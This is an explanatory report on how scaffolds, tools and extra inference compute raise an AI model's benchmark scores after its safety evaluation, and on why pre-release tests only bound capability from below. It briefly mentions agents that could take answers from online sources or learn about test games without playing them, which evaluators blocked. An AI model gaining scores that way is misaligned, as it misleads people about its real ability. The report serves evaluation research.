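# Capability gains from scaffolding, tools and inference compute after an AI model has been evaluated

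## What a capability evaluation measures, and what can change afterwards

An AI model can become more useful, and more dangerous, after its developer finishes training it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually works inside a larger system, in which a program gives it a task, carries out the actions it proposes and controls when it stops. Improving that program, connecting the model to better software or using more computation can enable the same model to solve problems it used to fail. This complicates safety testing, because companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, mainly before release, and choose safeguards partly on the results. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that such testing offers less protection as more of the progress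 comes from outside the model.

The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Running the trained model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token takes computation to process, so evaluators usually measure inference compute, the computation used to run a model on a task, by counting tokens. A token budget is the largest number of tokens they allow for one attempt.

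On its own, a language model only turns input into text. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call, such as a code interpreter, a browser or a database. The model calls a tool by writing a command, which a separate program called the scaffold has to run. Many sources call this program a harness. It also writes the prompt, manages the model's memory and ends the attempt. A scaffold can be very small. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a programming scaffold whose core loop takes 100 lines of code. The loop asks the model for an action, runs it as a command on the computer, shows the model the result and repeats.

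### One evaluation from start to finish

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several sets of tasks. One set was 12 public problems from FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

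The scaffold begins the attempt by sending the model the problem, the type of answer the checker expects and a list of the available tools: a command line, a Python interpreter and a tool for submitting answers. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, then typically writes a command, such as a short program that tests a conjecture on small cases. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and stops it with an error message if it runs longer than 180 seconds. It then adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This alternation of reasoning, action and result is called ReAct.

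The amount of text a model can take in at once is called its "context window", and the smallest among the six models was 200,000 tokens. To stay within this limit, the scaffold has the model summarise the older turns when the conversation passes 130,000 tokens, then replaces those turns with the summary. This step is known as compaction.

Eventually the model submits a small Python function that returns its answer. The scorer runs the function with a 30-second time limit and passes the result to a checking program specific to that problem, which marks it correct or incorrect without human judgement.

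In McFadyen and colleagues' survey of published results, every FrontierMath set-up that specifies a submission limit allows only one. Their own experiment allows up to 999. In one version, the model is told only that the scaffold has saved its answer; in the other, it is told whether the answer was right, and a right answer ends the attempt. If no right answer ends it, the attempt runs until the model has used 10 million tokens or a second language model judges that at least three submissions in a row amount to the same answer. An attempt scores 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers make five attempts per problem in each version and average the scores.

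Ten million tokens is less than it sounds, because the count includes what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the model rereads the conversation at every step. If a conversation grows by 1,000 tokens a step, it is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 5 million tokens by then.

### The score as a function of four things

For a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, the score can be written as P(w, s, T, b), where w is the model's weights, s is the scaffold, T is the set of tools and b is the token budget. Together, these four make up what is best called a system. P is an expected score because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the number in a report is an average over a few attempts. Rules about resubmission are part of s, while any signal that an answer was right is part of T because it comes from outside the model.

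Comparing results means little unless the scoring rule stays fixed. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the same runs without feedback by the first or last submission, instead of crediting any correct one, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

Benchmarks differ in which of the four arguments they hold fixed. SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix reported problems in real software projects, originally compared whole systems. Its leading entries ranged from simple loops to systems that generate several solutions and review them, so differences in score reflected both w and the other arguments. Its maintainers later added a "Bash Only" ranking, which gives every model the same minimal scaffold with only a command line, so differences in those scores mostly reflect w.

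An evaluation before release measures P at one setting of the last three arguments, written P(w, s₀, T₀, b₀). Readers often cannot tell what that setting was. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 42 gave no token budget, 47 no time limit and 28 no number of submissions. Reporting is even less complete in the academic literature. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of more than 18,000 papers that evaluate language models, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on or off.

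After release, anyone with access to the model can change s, T and b. They can write a different scaffold, connect a database the evaluators didn't have, or pay for more tokens. A developer that serves the model from its own computers keeps some control because it can watch for misuse and refuse customers, but it can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download. None of these changes alters w, so they don't add to the model's effective compute, the measure of training effort that some proposals for limiting AI development would cap.

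### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. How far an evaluation fell short of that depends on who is trying, and when. Let F(R, t) be the collection of all combinations of scaffold, tools and budget that an actor with resources R could build or buy by date t. The elicitation gap is then

G(R, t) = [the highest P(w, s, T, b) over all (s, T, b) in F(R, t)] − P(w, s₀, T₀, b₀).

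The weights are the same in both terms. R covers money, skill and access to restricted data, so a hobbyist and an intelligence agency face different gaps for the same model. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers now ask less often what a model is capable of and more often what an actor with given resources could elicit over a given time. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), states that elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. The assessors gave this part of the framework 75% and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those actors had.

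Similar terms are easy to confuse with this one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, uses the term "evals gap". Gringras and Salahshoor define a "publication elicitation gap" as the distance between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reader would assume it is about. Unlike G, this gap can include a change of model.

Testing can only bound G from below. Suppose an evaluator records 20% and somebody later reaches 35% with the same weights. That result shows that G, for that person at that date, is at least 15 points, give or take sampling error. Showing that G is at most 15 points would require showing that no scaffold, tool set and budget within the person's reach does better, including scaffolds nobody has thought of yet. Failing to find a better one is some evidence, but it depends on the quality of the search as much as on the model. The only guaranteed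 ceiling is the maximum score of 100%, which here allows G to be as high as 80 points. That ceiling rules out almost nothing on the hardest tasks, where recorded scores are lowest and a hidden capability would matter most.

People who do this work say much the same. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, says in its elicitation guidelines that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers having adversaries stand in for the people and models a developer does not trust, and concludes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a lower bound. Even where a score stops rising with the budget, they attribute the flattening to their protocol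 and do not rule out gains with another scaffold.

The definition also implies that, for a fixed level of resources, G does not shrink over time as long as the model stays available at no higher price, because old scaffolds keep working and people add new ones to F(R, t). G can be negative, since an actor with a hundredth of the evaluator's budget may never reach the recorded score. The recorded score can also be too high. METR's procedure lets evaluators correct failures they consider superficial, and METR warns that this will overestimate a model's capability if they excuse failures that were real.

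A score can be too high even as a lower bound if evaluators keep adjusting the scaffold on the test problems, because this will raise the score on those problems and perhaps on no others. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators therefore improve their agents on one set of tasks and take the score from another.

### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans and colleagues call improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training "non-model gains", and distinguish three kinds that matter today. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, which is a larger b in the notation above. Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and groups of cooperating agents, and covers s and the ordinary part of T. Asset gain comes from things the developer and its testers never had, such as classified data, undisclosed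 software vulnerabilities or specialised hardware, and corresponds to a T that only a few actors can assemble.

Their example of a systems gain is Big Sleep, a Google system that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. They credit it as the first language-model agent to discover a "zero day", a software flaw unknown to the people who would have to fix it. They also say that most products companies build on language models do nothing comparable, and that standard tools and prompts are now too common to change how dangerous a model is. The categories also differ in how they spread. Anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is published, but extra inference has to be paid for on every task, and a restricted asset stays with its holder.

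Their systems gain includes fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, meaning further training on a small specialised data set. Fine-tuning changes w, so G excludes it. This restriction matters because anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can fine-tune them, and G understates what such an actor can achieve.

The three gains do not simply add up, because the size of each depends on the values of the other arguments of P when it is measured. A larger inference budget doesn't help once the conversation has filled the context window, unless the scaffold can shorten it. Goemans and colleagues make a similar point about hacking agents, which need both a good system to recognise vulnerabilities and a lot of inference to search widely for them.

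### New models and bad evaluations

Two other things can be mistaken for a better system around old weights. One is a new model, which is easy to miss because developers often update the weights and keep the product name. An experiment by METR (2024) separates the effects. METR ran several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. With nearly the same basic scaffold, the raw pre-trained model succeeded 5% of the time and the June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time. Both are called GPT-4, but OpenAI had trained the model further in between, so this is a change in w. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold and tools, and the score rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the 5% and 38% scores could easily have credited the scaffold with the whole gain.

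Even the last step involved some training, although the acting model's weights stayed fixed. METR's best scaffold had the model propose eight actions at a time and used a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. GPT-4 is also long obsolete, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current models.

Gringras and Salahshoor run into the same difficulty. They illustrate how weak test conditions might compound by multiplying together the share of performance that remains under each one. Their factor for a missing scaffold is 0.53, but they note that the comparison behind it also swaps Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an unknown part of that loss is due to w.

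An apparent capability gain can also come from a badly run first evaluation. METR's guidelines list failures such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a wrong token limit that stops the run early, and automatic scoring that marks correct work as incorrect. METR calls these failures spurious and tells evaluators to fix them and run the task again, or to count the run as a success. It separates them from real failures that have no obvious fix, such as a model reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Poor scaffolds also lower scores. In the GPT-4 experiment, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so an evaluator who had relied on either would have recorded too low a score.

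G counts all of this, because it starts from whatever score the evaluator recorded. To separate the parts, let R₀ be the evaluator's own resources and t₀ the date of the test:

shortfall of the evaluation = best P within F(R₀, t₀) − recorded P

later gain = best P within F(R, t) − best P within F(R₀, t₀)

The two add up to G. Nobody can measure either exactly, because both depend on a best score that nobody knows, but it is often easy to tell which one a particular improvement belongs to. A bug fix or a larger token budget that the evaluator could have paid for at the time belongs to the shortfall, while a scaffold invented a year later belongs to the later gain. For someone relying on the recorded score, the distinction makes no difference to the present danger. It matters for forecasting, because an evaluator can fix a bug only once, while other people can keep improving scaffolds for as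 long as the model is in use.

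## How a better scaffold raises the score of the same model

Models often fail tasks for reasons that have little to do with what they learned in training. They lose track of something they worked out earlier, submit an empty file or stop too soon. A better scaffold can prevent these failures, and the score then rises by the share of tasks that the model had failed only for such reasons.

### What each part of a scaffold does

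A loop of action and observation lets a model read the error message from a failed command and fix the command. Without the loop, the model would have to write its entire answer at once and predict what its commands would return. As the loop continues, the conversation eventually outgrows the context window.

The scaffold has to manage the model's memory. The simplest policy, truncation, drops the oldest turns. Other scaffolds use compaction, ask the model to carry notes forward, or give it back its private reasoning from earlier steps.

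*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when truncating a model's history does harm. In short artificial episodes, a model sees a fact early and needs it much later to pick one of ten options. With the full history, OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the scaffold kept only the latest 24,000 tokens, the model still got all 200 right if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it got 15 right, about as many as it would by guessing. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast, except that it declined to guess when it couldn't look the fact up, so it scored zero. Truncation should therefore do little harm when the model can reopen a file containing the information, but a lot when the model had to work the information out for itself.

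In this experiment, truncation, which removes the oldest turns, cost 2.9 to 4 times as much as keeping every turn with gpt-6-luna, even though it used fewer tokens. Providers charge much less for text they have just processed, and truncation forces them to process the remaining text again.

A scaffold can also make the model plan before it acts, since it may otherwise start on its first idea and lose sight of what the question asked for. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a scaffold in which the model writes a plan without access to tools, restating the required answer format, and then carries out the plan from a fresh prompt. Starace predicted that this would help most on questions with attached documents, but the results did not support the prediction. The test was unlikely to show a benefit, because only 16 questions had such attachments, the weakest model failed most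 of them under any plan, and two of the strongest models already answered all the harder ones correctly without a separate planning step.

A scaffold can also divide the work among roles by calling the same model several times with different instructions and information. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. They tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday digital tasks across nine simulated apps. Without this scaffold, the agent tended to call an app's functions without reading the documentation, get the argument names wrong and then keep guessing. The failed guesses filled the context window until the agent lost its login credentials, and logging in again used up more space.

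The scaffold adds two roles alongside the main agent. A summariser shortens the history but copies credentials and earlier results word for word. A corrector compares each proposed piece of code with the documentation before it runs. The corrector has no access to the conversation, which prevents it from adopting the main agent's mistaken reasoning.

These roles mainly prevented mechanical failures. The number of tasks that failed mainly because of wrong arguments fell from 29 to 15, while the number that failed because of reasoning or planning errors rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues think that removing the mechanical errors exposed the model's weakness at planning. The counts are rough because another language model classified the failures and the paper gives the same baseline counts for two different versions of Qwen3-8B. Overall success on the 168 tasks rose from 5.4% to 8.9%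 (9 to 15 tasks) with the full-precision version and from 3.0% to 5.9% (5 to 10 tasks) with a compressed one, but the confidence intervals overlap. Because the corrector could not see the history, it sometimes invented credentials on the hardest tasks, and the scaffolded agent solved none of those tasks.

Some useful checks are simpler than adding a second role. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that agents working on SWE-bench often recorded their changes in the project's history before submitting. The evaluation then found no pending changes and received an empty solution. An instruction to display the pending changes before finishing raised the pass rate by over 2%. The agents had already written the code, so the empty solutions were not caused by a lack of programming ability.

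The stopping rule decides when an attempt ends. If the attempt ends too soon, the model leaves solvable tasks unfinished, and if it ends too late, the model may use up its whole budget on an approach that isn't working. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compares two agents that differ in one instruction. One must continue until it has completed the task, and the other must stop and report back whenever it is unsure how to proceed. A script responds to each report by reminding the model of its goal and telling it to carry on. This interruption raised average scores on two sets of games, even though no person answered the reports.

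### ARC-AGI-3 with a better memory

The largest well-documented scaffold effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games made by the non-profit foundation ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Twenty-five games are public, but official scores come from a separate Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize shows only to the model providers it tests, under agreements not to keep the data.

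A scaffold that loses earlier information does badly here because the player mostly needs to remember its own conclusions about the rules, which it can't look up again the way it could look up a line in a file.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, OpenAI, 2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, scored poorly. Bigio and Sanders found two problems with ARC Prize's official scaffold. It kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest turns once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

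Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI ran this test on its own model and had an interest in a higher score. It also reports only the combined effect of the two settings. But the change is easy to describe, uses features any customer can switch on, and gives the model no new tools or hints about the games.

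ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already used both settings, so the result doesn't show that anyone invented a better scaffold after the first evaluation. The 25 points are part of what the previous section called the shortfall of the evaluation. ARC Prize had accepted that shortfall on purpose by using one generic scaffold for every model.

ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison itself, on the Semi-Private set, with OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness keeps a plain-text history and invites the model to carry notes forward. Its Provider Adapter harness retains the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

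| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
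| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, which was also cheaper at every setting. Both sets of results are from the day Astra launched, so they show how much the harness mattered for this model but don't measure improvement after release.

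The differences within each column deserve less weight. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% may be noise. Chance might also explain why Astra scored 18 points higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort on the Standard harness, though that is a large difference to attribute to chance.

If an effort of "none" in the bottom row means that Astra did no private reasoning, there was no reasoning to retain, and compaction would have to account for most of the 61.5-point difference. ARC Prize does not break the difference down by cause.

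Lencevicius broke down the 63-point gap between two harnesses running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. Replacing truncation with summaries, while still inviting the model to take notes, recovered 86% of the gap without sending back any earlier reasoning. Summaries without the invitation recovered only 43%, and also retaining the reasoning recovered the rest. Notes and retained reasoning therefore look like partial substitutes, since either can preserve what the model has worked out. However, Lencevicius counted only one run per game for each configuration, and the share credited to retained reasoning depends on a single run.

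Astra relied heavily on notes when it ran on the Standard harness. ARC Prize describes a shorthand the model devised to track objects and plan moves, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Good notes may be part of why it scored 62.7% there.

### Why ARC Prize reports both scores

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them separately because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so the models can be compared, and leaves each model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

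OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with retained reasoning and compaction, because those match how customers use its products. This seems right for judging what a capable user could do with a model, since that user would turn both features on and have no reason to care whether a competitor's model had the same interface.

The more specialised a scaffold is, the harder it is to tell whether the score measures the model's ability or the programmer's. A programmer who has studied a game can write a scaffold that contains much of the solution. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that with a hand-made scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, excludes scaffolds built for these games from the official leaderboard and puts them on a separate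 community one. It still calls such work economically valuable, and predicts that the most general ideas will end up inside the developers' own products.

Some scaffolds built for these games have greatly raised scores on the public set. *Schema* (2026) reports four combinations of model and effort that scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in ARC Prize's basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% in the Schema harness. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of tools, because the basic harness has no tools. Comparing Schema with general coding agents is fairer, because they can also run code and keep notes. With those agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 cleared 14 of the 25 games and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cleared 15. Both cleared all 25 with Schema.

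*PRO-LONG* (2026) takes a simpler approach to memory. It keeps the complete history of a game in a log outside the context window, and the model searches this log by running code. With a limit of 500 actions, its scores are within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier scaffold's, and it uses between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from the makers of the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, compares their 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 to that model's official 30.16%. The post doesn't name its task set, but it mentions 25 games, which matches the public set, whereas the official score is for the Semi-Private set. Its agent could also run shell commands and Python programs. The 70-point difference therefore reflects a new scaffold, new tools and probably different games. ARC Prize also doesn't verify community submissions by default.

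### Comparing scaffolds on other tasks

Results on ARC-AGI-3 may overstate how much a scaffold usually helps, because memory matters so much in that benchmark. Starace's study used GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and ran five models from three companies on 139 questions, with three attempts at each.

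The study compares three scaffolds. The first two are the plain ReAct loop and the planner-then-executor design described above. The third has a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.

The largest gap was 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Three problems make this number hard to interpret:

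- The ReAct scaffold had different tools. It came with a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor.
- Many runs are missing. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, mostly because of a technical fault that hit Anthropic's models under the two more structured scaffolds. The 28-point figure leaves out the runs with this fault. Counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points.
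- Starace had planned to test the models with reasoning switched on, but switched it off to control costs. The gaps could be larger or smaller for models used in the normal way.

The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them avoids the first problem. Opus's scores with the two scaffolds are within five points of each other on the harder questions, with or without the broken runs. The tools could therefore account for much of Opus's 28-point gap.

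With other models, the scaffold changed the score even when the tools were the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 42.6% on the harder questions with the planner, actor and rater but only 22.5% with the planner and executor. Leaving out the faulty runs widens that gap to 26 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no missing runs, did better with the planner and executor, scoring 86.0% compared with 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. An evaluator who tried only one of these scaffolds would have underestimated one of the two models by more than 10 points.

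The structured scaffolds outperformed ReAct without using more computation. On the harder questions, models made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, about 9 with the planner, actor and rater, and about 6 with the planner and executor. Models also wrote fewer tokens with the structured scaffolds. After a failed tool call, they reached a correct answer more often than with ReAct, though Starace could not establish why.

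Rodionov's experiments suggest the opposite about cost. They compare four versions of an agent on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, using OpenAI's Codex, which lets the model run programs. The baseline and the stop-and-report agent differ only in the instruction described earlier. The third version adds a script that restarts a level after the player loses, so the model no longer makes that decision. The fourth is an older agent designed for ARC-AGI-3, which sorts its records by level and attempt and has to keep a written description of how the game works.

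The scores rise in that order for all four combinations of model and reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 at high effort went from 27.6% to 34.9%, 45.9% and 53.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort had less room to improve and went from 89.6% to 91.0%, 93.3% and 97.9%. The restart script is the most informative step because the agent's instructions already contained the rule that the script follows. Having a program apply that rule closed a third to three-fifths of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialised one.

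The better-scoring agents also cost more in every case. In tokens weighted by price, the specialised agent cost nearly seven times as much as the baseline for GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.7 times as much for Sol at maximum effort. Perhaps the scaffold raised scores only by making the model use more computation. Higher scores could also have raised the cost, since an agent that reaches more levels has more to do. Rodionov's experiments can't separate these explanations, which would require comparing agents with equal budgets.

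The stop-and-report instruction was less useful outside games. It raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark, but on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. That is roughly what one would expect if the instruction made no difference there.

Sol scored 89.6% with Rodionov's baseline, far above the 38.3% that OpenAI reported on the same games. The baseline's agent could write and run programs, saw each position as an image as well as text, and could take up to 1,500 actions per level. The difference shows how far a model's score can move, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

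### Scaffolds written by a model

People design most scaffolds by reading records of failed attempts and fixing whatever seems to have gone wrong. A model can do this too. Hao and colleagues built ReCreate, a system in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes and revises a scaffold for gpt-5-mini, a weaker OpenAI model.

The process starts from a minimal scaffold. The weaker model attempts a small batch of tasks, and Opus searches the records of each attempt for the cause of success or failure. It can look at individual actions, error messages, test results and the files the attempt left behind. For each task, it proposes a change to the prompt, workflow, tools or memory and gives a reason. It then combines the proposals for the whole batch, keeping those that should help with the type of task in general, so that the scaffold doesn't fill up with fixes for single problems.

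On data-science tasks, for example, the weaker model often tested its predictions on the data it had used to make them, which makes them look better than they are. It could test on separate data but didn't do so reliably. A scaffold rule that requires it to hold back some data for testing deals with the problem.

Hao and colleagues used about 20 tasks from each domain to develop the scaffold and the rest to test it. Across 13 test sets in programming, data science, mathematics and digital assistance, gpt-5-mini averaged 66.2% with the scaffolds ReCreate generated, against 60.1% with the best of three human-designed methods. The gain was 12.5 points on one set of data-science problems but less than two points on each of the two software projects. The human-designed methods were general prompting techniques, such as asking the model to criticise and revise its answer, so the results don't show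 whether ReCreate would beat a scaffold that an expert had tuned for the same tasks.

The gain also depended on which model wrote the scaffold. When gpt-5-mini wrote its own, the scaffold did not beat the human-designed methods in most domains. This suggests that when a stronger model comes out, it can write a better scaffold for an older model without human work. The older model's evaluators could not have tested a scaffold written by a model that did not exist yet, so this kind of gain is a real later improvement, not a shortfall of the original test.

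Other systems revise the scaffold during the task. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system for ARC-AGI-3 in which the model saves memories, writes reusable skills, starts helper agents and rewrites its own prompt as it plays. An evaluator can specify only the initial scaffold, and two attempts at the same game may end with quite different scaffolds.

An agent that revises its own scaffold also gets more attempts and more computation, which may account for some of its improvement. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tries to separate these effects on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It compares agents that keep refining their play with a fixed scaffold to agents that can also revise their memory, or their memory, skills and tools. It reports clear benefits from automatic revision in this setting. The games suit the method unusually well because each new level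 builds on rules the model has already discovered, so an early revision has many chances to help.

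## What access to tools and restricted data adds

A better scaffold helps a model make fuller use of the information it already has from training and from its context. Some tasks also need things that only a tool can supply, such as information the model lacks, an exact calculation, feedback on whether a step worked, or the ability to act outside the conversation.

### What a tool can supply

A tool that looks up a company's private records, or events after a model's training ended, lets the model answer questions it could otherwise only guess at, however long it reasoned. Records of the agent's own past can help in the same way. *PRO-LONG* tests a scaffold that keeps a searchable log of every move, including on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. GPT-5.6 played ten series of five games, with the log carrying over from one game to the next. The log made only a modest difference in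 the first game, but over all five, the agent's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The score is an estimate of how often a human player who got that far would go on to win.

Exact computation helps when a task needs more steps than a model can reliably work through in text. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the player steers two blocks through a maze. GPT-5.5, running in PRO-LONG, wrote a breadth-first search program that worked outwards from the starting position through every pair of positions the blocks could reach. The program found routes of more than 50 moves, and the agent scored 100% in all five runs. To do the same search in text, the model would have to keep track of every pair of positions it had already tried.

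Feedback matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If it can't tell when it has made a mistake, it completes the task about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Now suppose a tool exposes every mistake and the model can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the model completes the task about 82% of the time. In practice the benefit is usually smaller, because checks miss some errors and a model that fails a step once is likely to fail it again.

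Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that relies on this kind of checking. The agent writes a program that predicts the effect of each move in a game, then compares the predictions with everything it has seen so far. A mismatch reveals a mistaken idea about the rules before the agent wastes moves on it. The agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 but only 8 with GPT-5.4, so the check doesn't make up for a weaker model.

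A model needs the power to act when a task requires changing something in the world. It can explain how to unscrew a bottle cap using only text, but it needs a device such as a robot to turn the cap. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that its model Claude Fable 5.2 unscrewed a bottle cap by controlling a robot. Anthropic also says the model has become better at controlling robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. Most agent actions are more ordinary, such as sending a message or changing a file.

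Many tools do several of these things at once. A code interpreter carries out calculations, for example, and its error messages are feedback.

### Scores with and without tools

Some developers publish two scores for the same model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the makers rejected any question that models at the time could answer, and wanted questions that a quick web search could not answer. Search should therefore help less on this exam than on ordinary factual questions.

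According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's own evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The difference of 7.9 points amounts to nearly 200 questions, which is too many to attribute to chance. In the second run, the model could search the web, open pages, run code and write programs that called its other tools. The two runs also differed in these ways:

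- The run with tools used compaction every 50,000 tokens.
- It had a budget of up to 3 million tokens in total. The summary lists no budget for the run without tools.
- Anthropic blocked searches and page visits to sources known to discuss the exam.
- Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the transcripts for answers that came from such sources, and Anthropic re-marked confirmed cases as wrong.

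Compaction and a large token budget might have raised the score even without the tools. The blocking and the review, by contrast, remove points that the model could have gained by finding the answers online. The 7.9 points therefore measure the combined effect of changing the scaffold, the tools and probably the token budget.

The precautions against cheating are needed because tools can supply information the test designer meant to withhold. Rodionov had to take precautions too. His agent had broad access to the computer it ran on, and he closed several routes by which earlier versions could have learned about the games without playing them.

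The benefit of tools varies a lot between models. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which collects published results, quotes DeepSeek's own scores for its V4-Pro-0813 model as 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. The model trails Mythos Preview by 14.1 points without tools but by only 4.7 with them, so the scores without tools greatly overstate the gap between the two systems in use. DeepSeek doesn't describe its tools, so its model may have gained more because it needed tools more or because its tools were better.

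For the later Claude Mythos 5, a reader's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* gives 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, a difference of 5.5 points. Other developers publish only one score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 57.2% with tools but gives no score without them, so readers cannot tell how much the tools contributed.

*PRO-LONG* includes a cleaner comparison on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 always had the complete log of its game, and only the tools for working with it changed:

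| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Python made the largest difference, at 11.1 points. The other two steps are small, and chance could account for much of them, because the uncertainty on the final score alone is about 3.5 points either way.

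GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% with all the tools but no log. Removing the log lowered the score about as much as removing every tool except file reading. This makes sense because some logs ran to more than 320,000 lines, which is too much for a model to read at once, so it needs a program to find the few lines that matter.

### The programs GPT-6 Astra wrote

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, with a sandbox where it could run its own code. Astra wrote new programs for each game: parsers to turn the grid of coloured cells into a description of the board, game-state models to represent how the game worked, and search programs and planners to look for a sequence of moves that would reach the goal. Astra also kept notes, and for the more complicated games it wrote small software libraries.

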